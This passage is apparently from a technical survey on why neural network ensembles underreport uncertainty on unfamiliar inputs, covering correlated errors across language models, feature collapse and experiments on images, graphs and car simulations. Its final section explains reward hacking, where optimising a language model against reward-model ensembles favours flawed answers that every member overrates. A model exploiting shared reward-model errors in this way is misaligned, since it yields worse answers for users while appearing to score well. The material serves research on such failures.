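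On natural images, the overlap is only partial. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, ranked pairs of CIFAR-100 classes by how hard they were for each model to separate. The rankings were positively correlated across all the models compared, but the correlation was high between two small networks and much lower between a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) and a classifier that used features pretrained on a billion images.

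Language models allow a much larger test, because many developers have trained them separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

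Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 8 on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Some of this increase could come from faulty answer keys, since two accurate models would often give the same correct answer where the key marks it wrong.

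Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer when each answer is drawn from the model's own probabilities, and c_exp is that probability for independent models of the same accuracy. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching from transformers to the Mamba architecture may not be enough to restore diversity.

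Newer results also show that using models from different developers can do little to reduce the correlation between their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate.

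A lower correlation may not reduce shared errors by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} ,$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 20%, independent models accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 the figure is 9.8%, and with 0.26 it is 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 brings it down further, to 6.8%.

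Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. They found a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Shared acceptance of false claims was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With a second type of classifier, the correlation was also lower across families, but shared acceptance was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within them.

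None of these studies isolates simplicity bias. Language models from different developers share much of their training text, so they may have learned the same misconceptions from it. The studies also mostly use familiar kinds of questions, which aren't far from the training data. They do show that developing models separately doesn't make their errors independent.

Choosing models for their differences works somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared ensembles selected for diversity with others of similar capability. The diverse ensembles' majority votes were wrong less often on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was only about 0.2 wrong answers per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. It was largest, at 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. There the diverse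 ensembles also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 and left 5.5 more questions unanswered, so the improvement came from answering fewer questions.

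## Unfamiliar inputs with familiar or weak features

The layers before a network's last one, called the feature extractor, turn an input into a feature vector, which is all the last layer receives. If an unfamiliar input has the same feature vector as a training input, which researchers call feature collapse, the network must give both the same prediction. An unfamiliar input can also have features so weak that they barely affect the prediction. In both cases, the members of an ensemble may agree because little of what is unusual about the input affects their outputs.

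### Two inputs with one feature vector

Suppose that each input has two coordinates and that the label depends only on the first. Class A has x₁ = 1 and class B has x₁ = −1, while x₂ varies between −1 and 1 in both classes. An extractor φ that keeps only x₁ is enough to classify every training example correctly. It gives the training input (1, 0) and the distant input (1, 100) the same feature, 1, so

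$$h(\varphi(1,100)) = h(\varphi(1,0))$$

for every possible output layer h. A softmax layer gives both inputs the same confidence. A Gaussian process that measures distance between features gives both the same variance, which is close to zero because (1, 0) is a training input.

If every member of an ensemble ignores x₂, each one makes the same prediction at (1, 100) as at (1, 0). The training data determine that prediction, so the members agree, however much their last layers differ. Members that kept random leftover weights on x₂, like the linear models trained without weight decay, would disagree at (1, 100).

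Ensemble members can still disagree when their features collapse. One member might map a photograph of a frog to the features of a 3 and another to those of an 8, and their disagreement would reveal that the photograph is unfamiliar. The members agree only if they match the input to training examples of the same class, which is most likely when they discard the same information.

The variance can also be low when the two feature vectors are close but not identical. If the extractor multiplies x₂ by 0.001 instead of dropping it, the features of (1, 0) and (1, 100) are 0.1 apart. If (1, 0) is the only training point and the kernel is bell-shaped with length scale 1, the variance at (1, 100) is about 1% of its prior level.

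*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates collapse with a network trained to separate two round clouds of points in a plane, one for each class. The network's feature extractor squeezed the whole plane, represented by a grid of unrelated points, onto a single line. One grid point, marked with a star, moved from a part of the plane without training data to the middle of one class's features. A second network, constrained to roughly preserve distances, kept the star away from both classes.

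### Why training permits collapse

The training loss depends on the features only through the network's predictions on training inputs. In the two-coordinate example, these predictions can be equally good whether or not the extractor keeps x₂. Discarding information is often useful. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) describes the ability to ignore irrelevant features as a strength of classifiers. For example, a network that reads house numbers should ignore the colour of the wall.

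Weight decay pushes the weight on x₂ towards zero, because that weight adds to the penalty without improving the fit. Gradient descent can have a similar effect without weight decay. Kang and colleagues draw on proofs that, in certain ReLU networks without bias terms, gradient descent tends towards small weights that still separate the classes. When such a network is deep and wide enough, each layer preserves little more than one direction of its input.

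Ordinary test data resemble the training data, so they do not reveal the loss of information. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore consider performance on such data a poor way to compare models that may suffer from collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a check that estimates the density of the training features across feature space, then compares the densities at the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar input that has collapsed onto a familiar one has the same features, and therefore the same density. If the two sets of densities do not overlap, none of the tested inputs has collapsed onto a familiar one. An overlap does not prove collapse, because different feature vectors can have equal densities.

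*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that once familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap in feature space, no later processing of the features can separate them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that a classifier's uncertainty and its distances in feature space measure something other than unfamiliarity, so detectors built on them make unavoidable errors. It also argues that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not solve this problem.

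Information can also be present in the features but lost in the last layer. A class's logit is a weighted sum of features, and many of the weights are close to zero. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with one ImageNet class. Photographs of the class had an average logit of 8.96, and unknown objects that the network confidently assigned to it averaged 8.14. The paper's score, which compares an image's features before and after weighting with the averages for the class, separated the two groups better. It averaged 0.647 for photographs of the class and 0.369 for the unknown objects. Disagreement between ensemble members depends only on their outputs, so it cannot directly reflect information that the last layers suppress.

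### When the training objective rewards collapse

Some training objectives actively encourage collapse. Deep kernel learning places a Gaussian process on top of a feature extractor and trains both together, by maximising the probability that the model assigns to the training targets y. For N training inputs, the logarithm of this probability is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\log\lvert K+\sigma^2 I\rvert \;-\; \tfrac12\,y^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y \;+\; \text{constant},$$

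where K holds the kernel values between the training inputs' feature vectors and σ² is the noise variance. The first term, which contains the logarithm of a determinant, penalises complexity. The second measures how well the model fits the data.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, proved that the second term has the same value at every optimum. Let s² be the overall scale of the kernel, and write K + σ²I = s²A, so that A no longer depends on this scale. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives

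$$s^2 = \frac{y^{\top}A^{-1}y}{N} ,$$

and substituting this into the second term turns it into −N/2, whatever the extractor does. After training, two models can therefore differ in log p(y) only through the determinant.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues conclude that training shrinks the determinant of A by moving feature vectors together. For two training inputs without noise, the determinant is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the kernel value between them, and it falls from 1 to 0 as their feature vectors merge. With a bell-shaped kernel, the determinant reaches zero only when points coincide, so distinct points on a line still have a positive determinant. The paper, however, describes the determinant as vanishing when features are collinear. Its informal proof does merge two points, and it also requires the noise to approach zero.

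Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that s² is not fixed, because it depends on the extractor through A. They are the researchers who gave the method its name. When they substitute the best s² into the whole objective, training minimises

$$J = \frac{N}{2}\log\frac{y^{\top}A^{-1}y}{N} \;+\; \frac12\log\lvert A\rvert ,$$

apart from a constant. The first term still depends on how well the features fit the targets. Wilson and colleagues add that the original argument would also apply to an ordinary Gaussian process, which could shrink the determinant just by choosing a huge length scale. In practice this does not happen.

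The two-input example shows how far each side is right. If both targets are 1, J works out as

$$J = \frac12\log\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} ,$$

which falls from 0 at ρ = 0 to −2.65 at ρ = 0.99, and without limit as the features merge. If the targets are 1 and −1, the sign is reversed, and J rises to 2.65 instead. The objective therefore rewards merging inputs that have the same target and penalises merging inputs that have opposite ones. This is enough to encourage feature collapse. If (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same target, an extractor gains by dropping x₂, and a linear extractor that drops x₂ between 0 and 1 also drops it at 100. But the argument reaches unfamiliar inputs only indirectly, because they do not appear in the objective.

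In an experiment with 200 training points on a curve, Ober and colleagues found more merging than the two-input example suggests. Under the trained kernel, practically all inputs were almost perfectly correlated, although their targets differed. In five runs from different random starts, the data-fit term settled near −100, as the theorem predicts, and runs with less correlation ended with a lower log p(y). A network with thousands of weights seems able to shrink the determinant in ways that a single length scale cannot.

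Deep ensembles usually train with cross-entropy, which contains no determinant. Their collapse has to come from two other causes. Cross-entropy does not penalize a network for discarding information it doesn't need to fit the training labels, and training favors small weights.

### Weak features and the best constant guess

In the two-coordinate example, the only feature, x₁, is 0 for the input (0, 100) and 1 or −1 for training inputs, so this input does not collapse onto a training input. If the gap between the two classes' logits is 5x₁ + b, the gap for this input is b, so the bias alone determines the prediction.

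This resembles the drift that Kang and colleagues observed in real networks, towards the best prediction possible without seeing the input. That prediction is a constant, and its value depends on the training loss. Their tests included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, clip art of office equipment, blurred faces, skin lesions photographed in other countries, and Amazon reviews by new users.

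| Training loss | What the network predicts | Best constant prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Class probabilities | The class frequencies in the training data |
| Squared error | A number | The mean of the training labels |
| Gaussian likelihood | A mean and a variance | The mean and variance of the training labels |

To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a network's training data from a test set. For images, the classifier used features from a separate pretrained network. The unfamiliarity score is the average probability with which the classifier assigns test examples to the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The score describes a whole data set rather than a single input, and it can be high even when the network would have no trouble with the test set. For example,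 a test set containing only one kind of training image would be easy to distinguish from the full training set.

As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the best constant for all three losses. With equally common classes, the cross-entropy results could also mean that the logits shrink to zero, since equal logits give equal probabilities. But this can't be the general explanation, because with the Gaussian likelihood the predicted variance increased on unfamiliar inputs. The Amazon result is weaker evidence, because the researchers kept only the reviews that the network misclassified, and a network is probably less confident about those anyway.

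The drift is often far from complete. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, was still 80% confident on average when shown house numbers.

Kang and colleagues also report two clear exceptions. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits strengthened the features and pushed predictions away from the constant. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, did the same in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If every member of an ensemble had learned this, they would agree that a noisy photograph shows an older person.

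### How the biases take over

A typical layer computes

$$\varphi_{i+1}(x)=\max\bigl(0,\;W_i\,\varphi_i(x)+b_i\bigr) ,$$

where φᵢ(x) is the layer's input, Wᵢ its weight matrix and bᵢ its biases. Training aligns the weights with the few directions in which familiar inputs have strong features. An unfamiliar input tends to have less of its strength in those directions, so Wᵢφᵢ(x) is smaller. The effect builds up from layer to layer. If an input lost 40% of its strength at each of five layers, only 8% would remain, and the biases would largely determine the output.

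Kang and colleagues checked each step in networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, Wᵢφᵢ(x) shrank in the later layers, and a smaller share of each feature vector lay in the weights' main directions. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the outputs were close to the best constant. An ImageNet network showed the same trends.

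The theory explains the weak features better than the constant. For a two-class network with labels of 1 and −1 and a bias only in its last layer, the researchers proved that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples that the network separates by the smallest margin. The bias approximates the best constant only if the two classes are as common among these examples as in the whole training set. Suppose 99% of the patients in a training set are healthy, but half of the smallest-margin examples are ill. The sum is then zero, and the default prediction would be a 50% chance that a patient is healthy, instead of 99%.

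Tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, can also give a constant prediction, but through a different mechanism. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) considers inputs so unfamiliar that the model's attention weights all the table's rows about equally. Every such input then receives the same average of the rows, and so the same features and the same prediction. The paper presents this as the limit of a trend, not as an experimental result.

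### What a shared default does to disagreement

All members of an ensemble have the same training labels and loss, so they have the same best constant prediction. Their disagreement would shrink as weak features draw them towards it. For example, suppose two classes are equally common, and an input's features at full strength produce a logit gap of 5 in three members and −5 in the other two, as when three members relied on the digit and two on the vehicle. Suppose also that weakening the features multiplies all the gaps by the same factor.

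| Strength of the features | Members' probabilities for the first class | Total entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 (three), 0.007 (two) | 0.674 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.731 (three), 0.269 (two) | 0.689 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.562 (three), 0.438 (two) | 0.693 | 0.007 |

Three members favour the first class throughout, and two favour the second. As the features weaken, mutual information falls almost to zero, while total entropy approaches its maximum. A detector based on total entropy would flag the weakest input. One based on mutual information would probably rank it among the familiar inputs, even though the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. At a feature strength of 0.2, both measures could still work.

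In squared-error regression, ensemble members default to the mean training label when features are weak, and their predictions have no entropy, so entropy can't be used to detect this. Suppose an ensemble estimates ages from photographs and was trained on people with a mean age of 35. On an unfamiliar photograph of a 70-year-old, its members' predictions might have a spread of 4 years if the features were at full strength. At a tenth of that strength, the predictions would all be near 35, with a spread of 0.4 years. The error would be about 35 years, nearly 90 times the spread.

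If the members also predicted a variance, the total uncertainty would be appropriately large, because their default variance is that of the training labels, 400. The variance across their mean predictions is only 0.16, so the standard formula would label almost all of the total uncertainty aleatoric.

Rocha and colleagues consider this drift more dangerous in some respects than predictions that grow without limit, because people are less likely to question a plausible, middling value.

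The choice of loss can also make the default useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks with squared error to predict the reward for choosing each class or for abstaining. A correct choice earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the default is to abstain. On four data sets, these networks abstained more often as inputs became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

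### How this fits with certainty along rays

Drift towards a cautious constant is compatible with the theorem that ReLU classifiers become certain far from their data, because the two results concern different changes to the input. The theorem concerns moving outward along a ray, which multiplies every input value by a growing factor and eventually strengthens the features. Noise, blur or a new drawing style can instead remove the patterns that the weights respond to while leaving pixel values in their normal range.

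With b = 0, the two-coordinate classifier gives the input (0.05, 100) a logit gap of 0.25 and a confidence of 0.56. Multiplying the input by 100 raises the gap to 25 and brings the confidence to within about one part in 70 billion of 1. Scaling an input up in this way would take an ensemble of such classifiers from low confidence to near-certainty, with little disagreement between members at either end.

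Rocha and colleagues instead reconcile the results by restricting their claim of divergence to regression networks without normalisation, because softmax probabilities cannot grow without limit and normalisation layers bound activations. This restriction makes sense for regression, given what Ziomek and colleagues found about layer normalisation, but it does not settle the question for classifiers, whose probabilities are bounded but can still approach 1. Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (which rescales activations using averages over many examples) and with neither.

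### Detecting the absence of familiar features

Weak features may also explain why simple detectors of unfamiliar inputs work. Many flag an image when its largest logit is low. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that this works mainly because familiar features are missing, rather than because the network detects anything new. In a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes had about ten features with activations above 1, compared with about six for images from the other four classes.

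The researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, then blurred the object in each test image to distinguish features that responded to the object from those that responded to the background. Features that weakened must have depended on the object. They then examined 857 images of seven new kinds of object. Nearly all the variation in the largest logit came from object-dependent features that normally raised the logit. In the image with the lowest logit, these features accounted for 6.2 of the drop of 7.5 from the class average. In the novel images with the highest logits, the same features were stronger than average, so the classifier scored the objects as good examples of a known class.

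Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. The first was that the largest logit would detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features normally vary. Unlike the distance, the logit uses only the features relevant to a class. The AUROC scores matched this prediction.

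| Data set | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| Imagenette | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier new classes | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder new classes | 0.732 | 0.515 |

The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it seem new. Blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. The third was that training on additional classes would help by producing more informative features. Adding 80 classes to a network with ten known ones raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.757 to 0.886. Even after this training, new classes activated fewer features than known ones, and the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.588.

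Familiarity can also fail as a signal when an image contains both a dog and an unknown object. The dog activates familiar features, so the unknown object can go undetected. Ensemble members that had all learned to recognise dogs would probably agree on the image.

### Newer tests of both accounts

Experiments that vary how familiar the new images look weakly support the hypothesis. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) compared shrinking larger photographs to the size of CIFAR-10 images with cropping them. The shrunken photographs shared more features with CIFAR-10 and were harder to detect. Almost any detector would do worse on inputs that resemble the training data, so this doesn't show that the detectors respond specifically to missing features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the extreme case, in which networks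 confidently mistake new categories for similar ones from the training set.

The evidence is mixed on whether unknown images have larger or smaller feature vectors than known ones. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes PostMax, a detection method based on the finding that unknown images have larger feature vectors on large-scale data. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern. Even within one network, some known classes have larger feature vectors than unknown images and others have smaller ones.

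Larger feature vectors can be consistent with the mechanism proposed by Kang and colleagues, who measured the strength of features after multiplication by the next layer's weights. A long feature vector can produce a weak output if most of it lies in directions where the weights are small. But as Rabinowitz and colleagues point out, large enough features can produce a high logit for the wrong class even when the weights are small. An unfamiliar input can therefore lead to either a default prediction or a confident error, and the length of its feature vector is not enough to predict which.

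Averaging more members does little to make up for missing information if every member has the same kind of features. Dietterich and Guyer expected only modest improvements in detection from methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty using familiarity-based features. They argued that larger gains would require the members of an ensemble to learn different representations of the input.

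## Ensembles tested on unfamiliar data

Confident agreement lowers both total entropy and mutual information, whereas drift towards a cautious default lowers only mutual information. Tests on real tasks can therefore help to identify which of these mechanisms is involved, and it differs between image classifiers, graph networks, engineering models and the reward models used to train language models.

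### Images: the members share their doubt

Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They tried to detect images from nine unfamiliar data sets, which included ImageNet classes similar to the training classes, nature photographs (iNaturalist), textures, frames from colonoscopies and random noise. The first two columns are averages over all nine data sets.

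| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 | FPR@95, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Total entropy of the ensemble | 0.882 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Energy of a single network | 0.886 | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Average energy of the members | 0.902 | 43.4% | 40.1% |

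Mutual information across five networks was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of a single network. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to the members' own uncertainty. Members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident, but on most unfamiliar images each member already spreads its probability over many classes.

Arithmetic alone does not force this result. Mutual information cannot exceed ln C minus the average entropy, and ln C is 5.30 nats for 200 classes. With five members, it also cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, so the average entropy lowers the ceiling only once it passes 3.69 nats. Below that, the members could in principle be uncertain and still favour quite different classes. In practice they did not, and among images with the same average entropy, mutual information was about as high on familiar images as on most kinds of unfamiliar ones. Textures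 were a partial exception, where mutual information was slightly higher and total entropy, which includes it, did better than average entropy.

Low mutual information with high entropy is the pattern expected when features are weak and predictions drift towards a constant. If the members agreed confidently, entropy would be low too. These results are therefore evidence against using disagreement to detect unfamiliar data, but they do not show that ensembles are usually confident about unfamiliar photographs.

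The other exception was ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar images selected because a trained ResNet classified them confidently. Mutual information beat both kinds of entropy on it. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images, which left them room to disagree. Five other networks may not all choose the same class for an image selected because one network classified it confidently.

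Ensembles still improved detection when the researchers averaged a score over the members. They explain that each member acts as a detector and makes mistakes on different images, so averaging the scores cancels some of the mistakes. This requires the members to differ, but it does not use their disagreement about an image as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) applied one detection method, RankFeat, to five networks that differed only in their random seed. FPR@95 on the same unfamiliar images ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. Ordinary accuracy reveals little of this variation. Five of their DenseNet-121 networks had accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46% on ImageNet's validation images. Simpler scores varied less. With the largest class probability as the score, FPR@95 on iNaturalist ranged from 55.7%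 to 61.0% across those five networks. Averaging the networks' logits or features before applying a detector improved detection and made it more consistent.

In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, the choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. Energy is −ln Σₖ exp(vₖ), where vₖ is the logit of class k, so it is high when all the logits are low. Switching a single network from entropy to energy reduced FPR@95 by 14 points, while averaging either score over five networks reduced it by only 4 or 5. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's view that detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features, since that absence lowers the logits directly.

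Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish the method that produces an ensemble from the measure that summarises its predictions, so their high rating of deep ensembles does not contradict the poor results for mutual information.

### Graphs: smoothing limits disagreement

Graph neural networks make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as points on a road map, or about a whole graph, such as a molecule. In the most common kind, each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, which is called message passing. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of such networks on eight data sets.

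On the PEMS road network, the task is to predict traffic speeds at some points from measurements at others. The loss in the table is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the true speeds. The constant guess uses the same bell curve, fitted to the training speeds, at every point.

| Method | Loss | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
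| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant guess but was far too confident in its predictions. The difference in loss, 1.02, means that the constant guess gave the true speeds about 2.8 times as much probability density as the ensemble did, as a geometric mean over test points. Each network's variance estimate was too small, and the members disagreed too little to make up for it. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the training points, where it should have been lowest. The Gaussian process had an advantage because traffic speed varies smoothly along roads and the data set has no other informative features for a neural network to use.

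No other data set produced such a clear failure, but the benefits of using an ensemble were small. In earlier image studies, ensembles typically assigned the test labels about 20% higher likelihood than a single network did. The graph ensembles raised the likelihood by less than 1% in classification and typically by about 5% in regression, with a maximum of about 14% on the Chameleon data set. Ensembles of ten networks did barely better than ensembles of five.

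Even these gains came mostly from better average predictions. Vieira and colleagues removed the ensemble variance, which measures disagreement among members, from the regression formula, leaving the ensemble's mean and the average of the members' own variances. The loss barely changed on two of the three regression tasks they examined this way, so disagreement had contributed almost nothing on those two.

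These tests used data similar to the training set. To test unfamiliar data, the researchers trained networks on nodes whose neighbours have few links to each other and tested them on nodes whose neighbours are densely linked. On Artnetviews, a regression task, the share of variance explained fell from 60% to 36%. On Tolokers2, a classification task, average precision fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The ensembles' advantage in likelihood stayed below 3% on Artnetviews and 1% on Tolokers2, so disagreement between the networks didn't become more useful as errors grew.

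Vieira and colleagues link the lack of disagreement to message passing, which tends to make predictions similar at neighbouring nodes. They measure smoothness by the Dirichlet energy of a set of predictions z,

$$\mathcal{E}(z)=\sum_{\text{edges }\{i,j\}}(z_i-z_j)^2 ,$$

which is low when linked nodes have similar values. Let ρ be an upper limit on the members' average energy, and let E_min be the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the training labels. Suppose every member fits those labels exactly.

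Each member's predictions are the mean prediction plus a deviation. Because the energy is quadratic, the members' average energy equals the energy of the mean plus the average energy of the deviations. The mean also fits the labels, so its energy is at least E_min, which leaves at most ρ − E_min for the deviations. The deviations are zero at the labelled nodes, and values that start at zero and change little from node to node cannot become large nearby. The result is

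$$\sum_{v}\mathrm{Var}[f(v)] \;\le\; \frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U} ,$$

where the sum covers all nodes v. The number λ_U depends only on the graph and on which nodes have labels, and it is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.

For example, if only the two ends of a chain of nodes have labels, both zero, then E_min is 0. With ρ = 1 and one unlabelled node between the ends, λ_U is 2 and the variance at that node is at most 0.5. With nine unlabelled nodes, λ_U is 0.098 and the total variance is at most 10.2, or an average of about 1.1 per node. The limit on disagreement therefore rises with distance from the labels. But if message passing reduces ρ to 0.1, these limits fall by a factor of ten, even though the labels and distances are unchanged.

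Two other results fit this account. Averaging the members' weights into one network usually gave worse predictions than a single member did, so the members had reached different weights that computed similar functions. The largest gain in regression was on Chameleon, where linked nodes often have different values and a good model cannot be very smooth.

The bound is a limited explanation because it covers only predictions about nodes, and nothing guarantees that training keeps ρ small. It also doesn't explain why the Bayesian version of the same kind of network did better on PEMS. Smoothing seems to restrict disagreement without ruling out useful uncertainty. The networks share an inductive bias, as do regression networks that all continue in similar straight lines, but here the bias comes from how the architecture uses the graph.

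### Car bodies: the error grows faster than the spread

Engineers train neural networks to imitate slow physical simulations, and need to know when a new design is too unusual for the network to handle. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tested an ensemble of five networks that predict air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. The training set contained 3,252 fastbacks (cars whose roof slopes down to the tail). The test sets contained 100 more fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estate cars.

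Within a single car, the spread was a moderately good guide to where the errors were. The rank correlation between spread and error was about 0.55 for all three body styles. But the spread was too small from the start. On fastbacks, intervals that should have contained 95% of the true values contained 68%. After the researchers rescaled the spread using 100 other fastbacks, the intervals contained about 95% of the true values on all three body styles.

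The change of body style affected error and spread differently.

| Compared with fastbacks | Pressure error | Pressure spread | AUROC for telling the style from fastbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchbacks | +3.7% | +0.7% | 0.56 |
| Estate cars | +34.6% | +10.8% | 0.88 |

On the unfamiliar estate cars, the spread of the ensemble's predictions rose with their error, but by less than a third as much. Rescaling cannot correct this, because it multiplies the spread on familiar and unfamiliar cars by the same factor. The ensemble was still better at recognising estate cars as unfamiliar than the two alternatives tested, a Gaussian process on learned features and dropout, whose uncertainty also grew more slowly than their errors.

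Averaging the members' predictions shrinks their individual errors but not the errors they share, so comparing the average with a single member gives a rough idea of how much error was shared. On estate cars, the relative pressure error was 0.304 for one member and 0.280 for the average of five. If squared error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part that averaging divides by five, the shared part made up about 81% of that member's squared error. The same calculation gives 76% for fastbacks. These percentages are imprecise because they rely on a single member and on errors averaged over cars, but most of the error was evidently shared, and the spread between members does not measure shared error. For drag, which engineers care about most, averaging did not help on estate cars, where the error was 9.7% for one member and 9.9% for the ensemble.

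Estate cars differ only moderately from fastbacks. The shift was more extreme in Kurniawan and colleagues' models of carbon crystals, and the result was worse, as the spread levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. In both studies the spread could usefully rank some cases, but it understated how much the error had increased.

### Reward models: search makes rare errors common

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to improve the language model's output. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the developers use the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model, called the policy, to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Either method can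 raise the score while lowering the real quality of the answers, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. An ensemble of reward models is meant to prevent this, because an answer that one member scores too highly may not get such a high score from the others.

The tests on images, graphs and cars used fixed sets of inputs, so an error shared by all members affected the results only as often as it occurred in those sets. Optimisation against a reward model instead selects for high scores, and the answers that every member overrates have some of the highest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes every reward model in the ensemble score it above all normal answers. The highest-scoring of n answers then has the flaw with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.1% for one answer, 6% for 64 and 63% for 1,000.

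Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known form of the ideal policy,

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda} ,$$

where π_base(y) is the original model's probability of writing the answer y, r(y) is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. An error in the reward therefore acts exponentially, and more strongly as the penalty weakens. Suppose again that one answer in 1,000 has the flaw, that all other answers score the same, and that the policy uses the average reward of five members. The table shows how often the flaw then appears.

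| Penalty λ | All five members add 1 point for the flaw | Only one member adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.12% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 0.73% |

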